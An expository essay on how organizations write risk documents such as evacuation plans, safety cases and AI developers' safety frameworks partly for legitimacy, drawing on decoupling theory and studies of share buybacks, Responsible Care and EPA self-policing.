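# Risk documents written for legitimacy: fantasy documents, decoupling and ceremonial compliance

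## What risk documents are for

A risk document is a plan, audit, safety case, safety framework or risk report that describes a danger and how people manage it. Electric utilities write emergency plans for their nuclear plants, oil companies write plans for cleaning up spills, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published documents on how they intend to keep those systems from causing catastrophes. Regulators often require such a document before they let an organization operate.

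A risk document can help control a danger if writing or following it changes what people do. It can also show other people that someone is managing the danger. Most risk documents do some of both, and the second use is legitimate because people who live next to a chemical plant have good reason to want to know what its owners have prepared. But since the 1970s, some sociologists have argued that organizations produce many plans, audits and safety arguments that make them look in control while doing little to control the danger.

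### One evacuation plan, two uses

Suppose a chemical works stands beside a town of 6,000 people, and the company writes an evacuation plan. The plan contains a map of the routes out, the telephone number of a firm with ten buses, a description of the siren and the name of the manager who gives the order to leave. About 1,500 residents have no car. Each bus holds 50 people, so moving them all takes three trips per bus. A round trip takes 40 minutes, so the last group boards 80 minutes after the first. If gas from a ruptured tank would reach the houses in half an hour, only the first 500 of them get away in time.

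Someone at the company who works this out will want to act on it. She might hire more buses, tell people to stay indoors with the windows shut, or keep less gas on the site. The plan has then helped to control the danger, mostly through the thinking that went into it. The company could also write the plan without doing the sum. It could send the map and the telephone number to the regulator, the regulator could tick the item off and renew the permit, and the town could feel a little safer. The text might be identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires finding out whether the bus firm has heard of the arrangement, and what the company changed after its last drill, if it held one.

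Real evacuations can be much worse than this. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters on a scale no one has learned to handle, including the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear emergency. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, raises two problems that more buses would not solve. Moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if they cooperate and nobody panics, and the emergency workers may go home to look after their own families.

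Whether a plan can control a hazard therefore depends partly on whether anyone knows how to control it. In an interview with the environmental magazine Grist (2010), three weeks after the BP blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, Clarke said that responders had had some success with fairly small oil spills on enclosed waterways, where the oil stays still and crews can collect much of it, but none on the open ocean. But he thought the chemical industry and the airlines generally planned well, and airline pilots can report hazards to the US aviation regulator anonymously and without fear of reprisal.

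### Legitimacy, formal structure and ceremonial compliance

By showing that it manages a danger, an organization can gain legitimacy, the belief of outsiders and insiders that it is acting properly, which brings it support and resources. Most researchers start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), co-written by Suchman, reviewed 1,299 publications and conference papers on the subject. It dropped "desirable" from the definition, because the word invites confusion with status and reputation, and kept the idea of an organization that people perceive as appropriate.

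Legitimacy is a perception, so it can differ from one audience to another. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of an old food company. They call it "accepted" by shoppers, who take its safety for granted, and "proper" in the eyes of state inspectors, who check it regularly and pass it. They regard being proper as less secure, because the inspectors will check again. An organization can also be "debated", when people openly disagree about it, or illegitimate. The leading AI developers seem to be debated, and a debated organization has more reason than most to explain itself in writing.

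In *Institutionalized Organizations*, one of the founding articles of this field, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations survive partly by being efficient and partly by adopting the offices, policies and procedures that their society regards as proper. One of their examples is a No Smoking sign. The sign is meant to stop people smoking, but the building's owner needs it whether or not anyone enforces it, because without it the owner is open to a charge of negligence and the state could close the building.

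A sign like this is part of what Meyer and Rowan call formal structure, an organization's official offices, policies, goals and procedures. They describe it as a blueprint that the daily work may or may not follow. Risk documents belong to formal structure, as does the safety department that writes them. Ceremonial compliance means meeting a requirement in form because others expect the form, whatever effect it has on the work. An owner who hangs up the sign and lets everybody smoke complies ceremonially, and so does the chemical company that files its evacuation plan without counting the buses. Ceremonial compliance can still have an effect, since some smokers will obey a sign that nobody enforces.

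The safety case is the risk document whose purpose most openly includes persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. For the town and the chemical works, the main claim might be that everyone can leave before the gas arrives. Narrower claims about the warning time, the buses and the drivers would support it, each resting on a measurement or the record of a drill. The author writes to convince a reader, often a regulator. To convince a careful reader, she has to do the bus calculation, and may find that the main claim is false. She can skip it if the reader is careless, so the amount of control a safety case brings depends a good deal on who will read it.

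### Why ceremony need not be deceit

The people who write ceremonial documents often believe in them, and when they do, they are not lying. Clarke describes managers and experts who think they can evacuate huge numbers of people after a nuclear meltdown, and who present their plans as real promises.

Guillén explains in his review that utilities deal with storms and power cuts all the time and that their storm plans work, so they base their plans for nuclear accidents on them. An engineer who has restored power after a dozen storms has some grounds for confidence. But he has no comparable experience of a meltdown, so his work is unlikely to have shown him that the storm plan does not carry over.

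Meyer and Rowan defend the ceremony, writing that the confidence and good faith it generates are "in no way fraudulent". People who assume that their organization works as described commit themselves to making it work, and they quietly sort out among themselves whatever the official procedures get wrong. The ceremony may even be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. Meyer and Rowan decline to judge whether organizations that run like this are effective on the whole.

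A risk document written only for show can also turn out to be useful. A manager might write an evacuation plan purely to satisfy an inspector, hold a drill because the form requires one, and discover that nobody on the east side of town can hear the siren. The writers' sincerity, or lack of it, is therefore weak evidence of whether a document controls a danger. What staff did differently because of the document is better evidence, but outsiders usually find that much harder to learn.

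### The documents that AI developers publish

AI developers commonly publish a system card, which some companies call a model card, when they release a new model. The card gives basic facts about how the company trained the model, the model's known limitations, and the results of tests that staff ran before release. These often include tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack.

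A safety framework is a standing document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are built around what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. In their example, if a developer finds that a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it will tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time. The point of writing this down early is to decide on a response before the company has a finished product that it badly wants to sell.

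Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar documents, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed such policies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. Fewer make the more expensive commitments, with nine describing conditions under which they would halt a model's deployment and eight describing conditions under which they would stop developing one.

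The periodic risk report is newer. Anthropic first required it in the third version of its policy, in February 2026, and published the first one that month. Whereas a system card covers one model at its release, a risk report covers all the company's models in public use, plus any internal ones it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Under the July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a report is due every three to six months. Staff must set out how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence on their abilities and tendencies, and the safeguards in place. They must then estimate the risk that remains with those safeguards and explain whether, and why, the benefits justify it.

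The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy give final approval, and the company may redact sensitive passages from the public version. Anthropic commits to external review, in which a body outside the company assesses a fuller text, in two situations. The first is when the report covers models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The second is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it consults on changes to the policy, asks for a review, whether public or private. In other cases, Anthropic describes external review as a practice it will work toward. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

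Anthropic is fairly open about wanting both control and legitimacy from these documents. It publishes a companion list of safety goals, hoping to create "a forcing function" for work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. This is a mechanism of control aimed at the company's own managers. It also wants the judgments of external reviewers to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public as well as our employees", which is close to a textbook description of legitimacy. Neither wish counts against the company, since even an organization that controlled its dangers perfectly would want people to know it.

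In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. Few outsiders had assessed whether developers complied with them, in part because most of the frameworks were recent, the companies had released little information, and there were no standardized external audits.

Several theories from outside AI bear on the case. Meyer and Rowan explained why an organization's formal structure tends to separate from its daily work. Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that promise control over events nobody knows how to control. Michael Power, who studies accounting, argued that auditors drift toward checking records of the work instead of the work itself. The safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker described "safety clutter", the procedures and paperwork that pile up in the name of safety without making operations safer. All of them did this work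 before any AI company had published a safety framework, so none of them can have fitted the theory to the case. If they are right, what should we expect of the AI developers' documents, and does the record bear it out?

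## How formal structure separates from daily work

Until the 1970s, most researchers explained an organization's structure by the work it had to coordinate. A factory with 5,000 workers needs more supervisors, departments and written rules than a workshop with five, and a well-coordinated factory should outcompete a poorly coordinated one. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who traced the rise of bureaucracy to expanding markets and centralized states.

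Meyer and Rowan argued that the need for coordination cannot be the whole reason organizations have so much formal structure, because the structure does so little coordinating. Researchers who went inside organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were often too vague to coordinate anything. Meyer and Rowan wanted an explanation that would hold even if hardly anyone followed the formal structure.

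### Why organizations adopt the same structures

Meyer and Rowan concluded that organizations take much of their structure ready-made from the society around them. Some ways of doing things come to be treated as rules, which they call rationalized myths. Under such a rule, people treat a social purpose as a technical problem with a proper means of solving it. So many people accept the rule that no single manager can decide to ignore it. A company that wants good recruits, for example, sets up a personnel department with trained staff and standard tests because people expect a modern company to hire that way.

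A "myth" in this sense may be true or false. Personnel staff may well choose better recruits than a foreman would, but the company and its competitors set up personnel departments without checking whether they do.

Some of these rules start as a practice that worked in one place, and professional bodies, schools and courts then turn it into a general standard. Others get their force from the state, through laws and licences. Powerful organizations also try to shape the rules. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, car makers try to influence both the legal standards for a satisfactory car and the rules judges use to decide whether a manufacturer is liable. So a company that appears to conform to its industry's safety standard may have helped to draft it.

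The first of the paper's six propositions is that organizations form and grow by building such rules into their structure. The second is that the more modernized a society is, the more of these rules it has and the more areas of life they cover. Safety is one example. As accidents and pollution became public issues, professions and programmes developed to deal with them, laws and union policies endorsed these efforts, and organizations adopted them.

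According to the third proposition, organizations that adopt the approved structures gain legitimacy, which brings them resources and better odds of survival, even when the structures do nothing for their output. The No Smoking sign is a small example of this.

Their example of econometric analysis, the statistical modelling of economic data, is closer to a risk document. Even if nobody reads, understands or believes the analysis a firm attaches to its plans, it makes those plans more respectable to investors, customers and the firm's own staff. If the plans fail, managers can use the analysis to show that they decided prudently. A risk document can be useful in the same way after an accident, when the company has to show that it took reasonable care, so managers have a reason to keep one on file even if they never expect to use it in daily work.

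Conformity can also affect how much an organization appears to be worth. Accountants often cannot measure what a safety department contributes to output, so they assume it is necessary and value it at what such services cost elsewhere. Meyer and Rowan write that, in the extreme case, the government may pay a large defence contractor for following the agreed procedures even if the weapon does not work.

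### When nobody can easily judge the output

Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a continuum according to how much they depend on conformity. At one end are producers whose customers can judge the product. For example, a customer can inspect a car before buying it, and a government can declare it unsafe. When products are this easy to judge, a market tends to develop, buyers gain rights of inspection, and success often depends on efficiency.

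Organizations such as schools, research units and government agencies are at the other end, with less certain methods and results that are harder to appraise. For example, it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate in court than a car. Since neither staff nor outsiders can settle their doubts by measuring efficiency, both trust certificates, accepted procedures and the presence of the right departments instead.

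An organization can move along this continuum. In Meyer and Rowan's account, American schools once gave fairly specific training and faced strict tests of efficiency. Later they offered vaguer services, and people judged them by whether their teachers and courses had the proper credentials. An organization may even help make its own output harder to judge, which weakens other people's claim to inspect it.

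Protection against rare disasters must be among the hardest outputs to appraise. A chemical works with an excellent evacuation plan and one with a useless plan will probably both go decades without a major gas leak, so their safety records will look the same. If Meyer and Rowan are right, regulators and neighbours will tend to judge the plan by its form, such as whether it exists, has the usual chapters and is signed by a qualified person.

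### A school with the wrong curriculum

Organizations that survive by conforming to approved structures still have work to do, and those structures often get in the way. Schools were the case Meyer and Rowan knew best. *Notes on the Structure of Educational Organizations* (1975) describes teaching, presumably a school's central activity, as largely outside the control of the school's structure. Educators do not agree on any teaching method that reliably works, so they struggle even to set standards.

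They can, however, agree on categories. In *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems*, Labaree (2023) describes what he calls Meyer and Rowan's Schooling Rule, under which education takes place when a certified teacher teaches a standard topic to a registered pupil in an accredited school. An official can check all of this from an office, without watching a lesson or questioning a pupil.

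A state requirement that all fourteen-year-olds take algebra can make sense as a general rule and still not suit a class in which half the students cannot yet add fractions. Meyer and Rowan expect this problem wherever general rules are applied to particular cases. They also describe rules that cost money but improve only appearances, such as a requirement that a bus company run a route with few passengers. Other rules contradict each other, so government officials, individual teachers and people at levels in between may each claim to decide what a school teaches.

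The school could try any of the four responses that Meyer and Rowan call partial solutions. It could resist by refusing to teach algebra, but it would struggle to prove that its own course was better, and it would put its accreditation and funding at risk. It could isolate itself, teaching algebra to the letter and ignoring complaints, until parents and teachers lost patience. It could acknowledge the mismatch cynically by announcing that the required course is useless for these pupils, which would be candid but would also tell parents that the school is failing at its official task. Or it could promise reform, such as a new mathematics programme in two years' time, and so admit that the present one is inadequate.

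Meyer and Rowan think that organizations usually decouple their formal structure from their activities quietly. For example, a school's timetable lists algebra with a certified teacher, but she closes the door and spends October on fractions. The head teacher has a fair idea of this and does not ask. Later writers call this policy–practice decoupling, in which staff do not carry out a stated policy, or do so only in part. In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy, but it does little for its purpose.

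The fourth proposition explains decoupling. Trying to control the work closely would bring the conflicts into the open and reduce the organization's legitimacy, so its official structures become separated from the work and from each other. If the head sat in on every lesson, she would collect evidence that the school was breaking the rules, and would then have to act on it or hide it. Meyer and Rowan write that close alignment in such an organization "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency".

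The arrangement can serve the pupils well, since they need to learn fractions. But by giving teachers room to use their judgment, the school also loses its means of noticing bad teaching. If the teacher next door spends October showing films, the timetable, the register and the certificates will look exactly the same.

### How to recognize decoupling

Meyer and Rowan describe several signs that formal structure has separated from daily work. Managers leave the work to professionals and do not supervise it. They keep goals vague or define them as activities rather than results, so a hospital aims to treat patients, which it can always do, instead of curing them. Organizations also avoid data on results, and Meyer and Rowan say that hospitals tried to ignore cure rates, public services avoided data about their effectiveness, and schools played down measures of achievement. Managers neglect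 to carry out programmes, and inspections become ceremonies. Staff settle practical problems among themselves and value colleagues who are easy to get on with, partly because applying the official rules would cause trouble. Across an industry, organization charts look alike while daily practice varies a good deal.

The chemical company with the evacuation plan could show most of these signs. Its stated goal might be "to maintain a high level of emergency preparedness". Its annual report might give the number of drills held but leave out how long each took to clear the town. The regulator might check that the plan had a signature and the current year's date.

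Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. A hospital manager leaves surgery to surgeons because she cannot do it herself, and a small clinic may have too few patients for its cure rates to mean much. Missing outcome data seem the most telling sign, since an organization that wanted to control its results would normally try to measure them. This sign is weaker when results are hard to measure. A company planning for a disaster that has never happened may have only drill times to collect.

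Schools and hospitals in many countries now publish far more results than they did in 1977, so the examples are dated. Rowan has revised his view of how loosely the parts of a school are connected. In *Rationality and reality in organizational management*, Rowan (2002) asked researchers to study the "tangled" ties that run through the whole system, not only whether one element is tightly or loosely tied to another.

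### Confidence in place of inspection

Meyer and Rowan say that a decoupled organization holds together through a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. Drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people help one another save face, they describe how colleagues keep out of each other's territory, use discretion, and overlook what does not fit. Their fifth proposition is that the more an organization draws its structure from rationalized myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith, both to its own members and to outsiders.

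Meyer and Rowan do not regard the confidence as fraudulent, because the commitment of people like the teacher with her fractions keeps the school running. Still, a parent who reads the timetable will get a false idea of what her son did in October, even though nobody meant to deceive her.

Inspection threatens this arrangement, because sending an inspector implies that someone may not be acting competently or in good faith. The sixth proposition is therefore that these organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders. Meyer and Rowan add that the outsiders tend to cooperate. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments accept credentials and vague goals at face value, since maintaining a stable relationship with an approved school is easier than repeatedly checking on it. Similarly, a regulator who files a company's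 evacuation plan without reading it takes part in the ceremony along with the company.

On this account, serious evaluation often comes from someone with a reason to weaken the organization. Meyer and Rowan observed that the American federal government liked to evaluate social programmes run by state, local and private bodies, but usually did not evaluate those it fully controlled. An accurate critical review of a risk document may still come from a rival.

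They do not judge decoupled organizations as a whole because they see both harms and benefits. Decoupling shields work from tests of efficiency and so produces some ineffectiveness. It also binds people to the organization's larger purposes, and they think this could make the organization more effective in the long run than close control of every daily task. For teaching, that seems plausible to people who have worked under a good head teacher. It is less reassuring for emergency plans, because teachers meet their pupils every day and can correct their mistakes, whereas the people who would carry out an evacuation may get no practice except in drills.

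Meyer and Rowan report no new data. They argue from examples and earlier research, and end by proposing studies, including an experiment to test whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans included econometric projections.

### Can people believe in a structure they know is for show?

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, share much of Meyer and Rowan's outlook but find a contradiction in their 1977 argument. Meyer and Rowan at first treat a structure as institutionalized when people take it for granted as effective and necessary, which ought to mean that it shapes what people do. Yet later in the paper, institutionalized structures are the ones that are separate from what people do. Staff who think of a policy as a front for outsiders hardly take it for granted. Tolbert and Zucker call it an "unanswered riddle" how a structure could keep its symbolic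 value when people widely know that it has almost no effect on behaviour.

Part of the answer may be that people know different things. The teacher knows what she did in October, the head teacher guesses, and the parents see the timetable. People can also doubt one example and still believe in the general practice. Perhaps nobody in a firm trusts this year's econometric forecast, but everyone agrees that a serious firm should have one. Face-saving would help to keep such private doubts from being openly acknowledged, and Meyer and Rowan say that cynically admitting the mismatch sabotages an organization's legitimacy. If this is right, decoupling should be vulnerable to publicity, and one newspaper article could destroy within a week the confidence that the school had kept up for years.

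The objection is stronger against some of the research that followed. Tolbert and Zucker complain that many later studies describe organizations that deliberately put up a false front to get something from someone powerful. An older approach, resource dependence theory, already explains that behaviour by holding that organizations respond to whoever controls the money, permits or customers they need. Tolbert and Zucker cite a study by Gerald Salancik of firms with federal contracts. The more a firm depended on the government, the more it advertised its compliance with affirmative action law by creating official posts and writing up its programmes and policies. Nobody in those firms had to take the documents for granted to act this way, as long as they knew their firm depended on government money.

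The two explanations lead to different expectations. A company that writes safety plans because a regulator controls its permit will probably stop, or write shorter ones, when the regulator loses interest. A company whose managers assume that responsible companies have safety plans will keep writing them. For this reason, Tolbert and Zucker suggest testing the institutional theory in settings where no powerful body forces organizations to adopt a structure, or comparing those settings with ones where the law requires it. They had already made this comparison for civil service reform, using American states that did and did not require it by law.

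Tolbert and Zucker also question the theory's tendency to assume that ceremony costs little compared with the support it brings in, since writing a policy and staffing an office take time and money. They wrote that the research available in 1994 did not show how the cost of creating formal structure compares with the gain, or whether organizations regularly decouple that structure from their internal workings. So seventeen years after the 1977 paper, there was still no good evidence that decoupling, its central claim, was common.

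In their own account, institutionalization comes in degrees. A few organizations first invent a structure to solve a problem of their own. It then spreads as managers watch one another and as promoters, such as consultants or a new profession, make a general case for it. Newcomers take it for granted only later, as universities do with tenure and airlines do with drinks on flights. A structure gets that far only if it meets little opposition, is continually promoted and is strongly linked to the results people want. Without visible results, it is apt to give way to a newer structure that promises the same thing. Meyer and Rowan give less reason to expect this, because in their account missing results do an organization little harm.

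Research in this tradition has not become much more coherent. Tolbert and Zucker found very little consensus on how to measure institutionalization. Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer (2019), in *Uninhibited Institutionalisms*, describe growing criticism of institutional theory as too broad, dispersed and confusing.

### Organized hypocrisy

Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, describes a close variant of decoupling. He argues that many organizations face outside groups with incompatible demands, and that they keep everyone's support by responding to some groups with talk, others with formal decisions, and others with goods and services. He calls it hypocrisy when these responses contradict one another.

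His best example comes from a Swedish town that he calls Runtown. Voters wanted many large building projects, but the town could afford about one. Before an election, the leading politicians drew up a list of 44 investments with a new school at the top, and they campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians moved the school to second from last on a new list. The next year's budget left the school out and included four other projects, of which the town built one, a new Town Hall. In less than a year, the politicians had backed many projects in their speeches, lists and budgets but had paid for only one.

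Formal structure can separate from daily work without any individual being a hypocrite. Different groups in an organization often do the talking, the deciding and the producing, and their independence can lead to inconsistency. Brunsson agrees with Meyer and Rowan on this.

He goes further than they do in suggesting that talk can make the opposite action easier. A government with a socialist reputation may find it easier than a conservative one to hold down wages, and the most extensive socialization of Swedish industry came under a liberal government that took over after 44 years of socialist rule. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency*, a later essay, uses the term "reverse coupling" for cases where an organization's actions counteract, and so compensate for, its managers' ambitious talk. For risk documents, this possibility is more worrying than neglect, because a company that has published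 a very cautious safety policy might find it easier to do something dangerous once the policy has satisfied the people who would have objected.

Brunsson based his argument mostly on Swedish local governments, where airing disagreement is part of a politician's job, so it may fit companies less well. But he expects companies to become more like governments as they depend more on the state and face a wider range of demands.

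Brunsson also warns against reading too much into a match between words and deeds. Sometimes politicians make a decision and administrators then carry it out, which he calls implementation. But administrators may instead start with something they have done or want to do and persuade politicians to adopt a decision that describes it, which he calls legitimation. He thinks legitimation is the more reliable way to get complicated things done, because the people who must act already agree. It also produces documents that describe the work accurately but did not guide it. An outsider who finds that a company's safety policy matches its practice still has to ask whether the policy shaped the practice or was written to describe it.

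## Studies of when organizations do what they announce

Decoupling is hard to measure because outsiders seldom see it. To find out how common it is, researchers need records of both what hundreds of organizations promised and what they then did. Most of the early evidence came from observing one school or college at a time, which can show that decoupling happens but gives little indication of how often it happens or which organizations are most prone to it. American companies leave both kinds of record on a few subjects, including share buybacks and toxic chemical emissions.

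### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not make

In the 1980s, large investors in American companies worried that managers were spending spare cash on acquisitions and perks. A company could reassure them with a buyback program, in which it returns cash to shareholders by buying its own shares. The board approves a written plan giving the number of shares, the reasons and the source of the money, and the company releases parts of the plan to the press. But the plan does not say when the company will buy, so managers can buy a tenth of the planned shares, or none, without breaking any promise in it.

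Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9 percent a year of the shares it made available. For plans from the preceding ten years, companies had left an average of about 57 percent of the shares unbought.

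The researchers expected the gap between announced and actual buybacks to be widest where the chief executive had most power over the board, because a buyback takes cash out of the chief executive's control. They measured that power by the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', the share of directors who had joined later, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives did buy less, after controlling for cash flow, debt, size, performance and industry. The difference was small: companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average bought about 0.4 percentage points less a year, against an average of 9 percent.

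Directors' experience on other boards made more difference. Westphal and Zajac checked how far the other companies where a company's directors held board seats had carried out their own buybacks. If those companies had bought none of the promised shares instead of all of them, the company's own purchases were about 2 percentage points a year lower. The difference was about 3.5 points when the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average.

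Failure to follow through also seemed to carry over from one kind of policy to another. Many companies had earlier adopted long-term incentive plans, meant to tie the chief executive's pay to results for shareholders, and 54 percent of these plans never granted any shares. Companies that had adopted a plan without granting shares went on to buy back fewer of their own shares, as did companies whose directors had seen this happen elsewhere. Directors may have learned that an announcement could be enough, but the data cannot rule out that companies with a relaxed view of such promises recruited like-minded directors.

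An unfinished buyback can also have an ordinary cause, such as a lawsuit, a price war or a research project that needs the money. Westphal and Zajac argue that such surprises should occur more or less at random, so they would not produce the pattern with chief executives and directors. That seems right about the pattern, but it doesn't settle how much of the 57 percent was for show, since some boards probably meant to buy and changed their minds.

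### Investors rewarded the announcement

In an earlier paper, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), Westphal and Zajac examined more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that share prices could rise significantly when a company adopted an incentive plan, even if it never put the plan into effect. Adopting a plan for show also deterred other, possibly effective reforms that would have weakened the chief executive's control over the board.

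The same thing seems to have happened with buybacks. In the 2001 paper, Westphal and Zajac cite another study of theirs in which investors also responded well to programs that companies did not carry out, and showed no sign of growing more sceptical as unfinished programs accumulated. They suggest two reasons. First, an investor who doubts a program can still profit from the announcement if other investors believe in it, so private doubt need not lower the price. Second, in the many finance studies of buybacks from that period, researchers never considered that companies might not make the purchases, so nobody had much reason to check.

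Companies in which pension funds, banks and other institutions held more of the stock were, if anything, less likely to carry out their buybacks, even though these investors had pressed hardest for such programs. Westphal and Zajac suggest that large holders have difficulty selling their shares and value the formal signs of good governance, which makes them easier to satisfy with a symbolic program. The relationship weakens in their fullest statistical model, so it may be negligible.

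Anyone could have used commercial databases and the financial press to compare a company's announced buyback program with its actual purchases, and a great deal of money depended on the answer. If investors rarely made that comparison, readers of a company's emergency plan seem even less likely to check it.

### A safety code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the American chemical industry was already poor, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones.

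The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes listing more than 100 management practices. The codes governed practices rather than results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say by how much, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to verify the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

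In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) explain why such a program might work anyway. Executives can embarrass a laggard at a closed meeting, the codes can gradually change what managers regard as normal, and companies can teach one another cheaper ways of cutting waste. But a company can also join, benefit from the better reputation and do nothing. They add that a shared code may even leave outsiders less informed, because without it each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way and critics could have learned from the differences. Membership also offers some protection after an accident, because the company can say it was following accepted practice.

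To see which happened, they used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, starting before Responsible Care existed. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

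The companies that belonged in 1990 tended to be large, focused on chemicals and well known. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names or brands they recognized. Members also polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same line of business. This fits the idea that companies joined for protection, though heavy polluters may also have joined because they had the most to learn from their peers.

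After joining Responsible Care, members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, though the gap was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. This removes any permanent difference between members and non-members, but the estimated effect of membership then depends only on companies that joined or left during the period. In this comparison, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care made members worse, and more confident that it did not make them better.

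The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped most among non-members, by turning the attention of campaigners and regulators toward them.

Members may have looked dirtier than they were in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. If so, and if they had less left to cut, their later progress would also look slower. The study did not examine accidents, worker safety or emergency preparedness, which the codes also covered. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison cannot show what the members would have done without the program.

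The industry was changing the program by the time the general press reported the finding. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In the same article, Lenox credited the industry's long-run progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

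### Self-policing under a regulator's eye

Companies can also promise a regulator that they will police themselves. Under a policy from the 1990s, the EPA reduces penalties for organizations that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. A plant that takes up the offer tells the agency that it has a working system for finding its own faults.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a promise to self-regulate leads to better compliance. They studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

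These two results can be reconciled, even though surveillance is itself a form of pressure. A plant that promises to police itself because the regulator has just threatened it has reason to promise whatever will end the threat. If it volunteers, its managers probably already wanted to comply to some degree, and regular inspections make it harder for them to neglect compliance when money is short. Short and Toffel interpret the findings in much this way, as evidence that enforcement can either support or undermine an organization's own motives for complying. The volunteers may also simply have been better run.

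Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so self-policing worked worst at the plants that most needed to improve. They conclude that self-policing can usefully supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

### Carrying out a policy that does not work

In the buyback study, a company that bought fewer shares than it announced clearly had a gap between policy and practice. Responsible Care is harder to classify because emissions data can't be used to distinguish between two possibilities. Members may have ignored the codes, as King and Lenox suspect many did. But a member could also have adopted all of the 100-odd practices, including the committees, training and annual reports they called for, and still emitted as much as before.

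In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) named the second possibility means–ends decoupling. They reviewed the research and argued that scholars had concentrated on policies that nobody carried out and had overlooked this more common and consequential problem. In *Decoupling revisited* (2012), a study of American non-profit organizations written with Hokyu Hwang, they called the two kinds of decoupling "symbolic adoption" and "symbolic implementation".

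The chemical works with the evacuation plan could show either kind of decoupling. If it files the plan but never contacts the bus firm, that is policy–practice decoupling. It could instead sign a contract for the ten buses, hold a drill every spring and train a manager to give the order. An auditor would then find everything in place, but ten buses are too few, so most of the residents without cars would still be waiting when the gas arrived.

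Bromley and Powell think organizations have become less likely to ignore their own policies and more likely to carry out policies that don't achieve their aims, because outsiders now demand much more accountability and transparency. An organization that ignores a policy it has adopted is more likely to be exposed than it was in 1977, when Meyer and Rowan described inspection as something everyone politely avoided, so carrying out the policy has become safer. But an inspector can check whether a company held a drill much more easily than whether the drill would save anyone, so the new scrutiny falls mostly on activities. It can make companies carry out their policies without making those policies any more effective.

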